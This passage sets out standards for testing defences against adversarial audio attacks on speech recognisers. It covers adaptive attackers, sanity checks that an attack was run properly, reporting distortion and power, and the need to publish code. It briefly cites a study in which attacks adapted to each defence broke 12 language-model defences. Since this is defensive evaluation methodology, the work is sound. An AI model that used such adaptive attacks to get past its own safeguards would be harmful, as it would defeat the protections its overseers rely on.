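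The test should assume that the attacker knows exactly how the detector works. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. A random cut point, newly chosen for each clip, meets both conditions. A secret second recogniser is harder to justify, because replacing it means training another one.

The team also has to show that the attack was working properly. If doubling the number of optimisation steps raises its success rate, the attack had not finished. Allowing larger changes to the audio should never make it less successful, and with no limit it should succeed every time. If the detector makes random choices, the attack should first succeed with those choices fixed. An attack that can use gradients should also do better than one that cannot. If an attack fails any of these checks, it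 is probably faulty, so its failure to beat the detector is not evidence that the detector works.

A success rate means little without the distortion it required. Perturbation attacks are best reported as a curve of success rate against loudness, or as the typical distortion needed if the attack has no distortion limit. Ultrasonic and laser attacks should instead be reported with the power, distance, and number of sources used. An attempt should count as a success only if the same clip produces the attacker's command and gets past the detector at its fixed threshold.

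Meeting these standards does not prove that a detector is robust. Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences, nearly all of which had already been through some adaptive test. The designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a similar problem with language models, where teams often test defences on a fixed collection of known attacks. Attacks adapted to each defence fully or substantially broke 12 such defences in that study. A fixed set of hostile clips can show whether a software update has made a detector worse, but not how the detector would fare against a new attack.

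Carlini and colleagues ask teams to publish their code and trained models so that others can attack their defences. In 2019 they estimated that about ten papers proposed a defence for every one that re-tested earlier defences.
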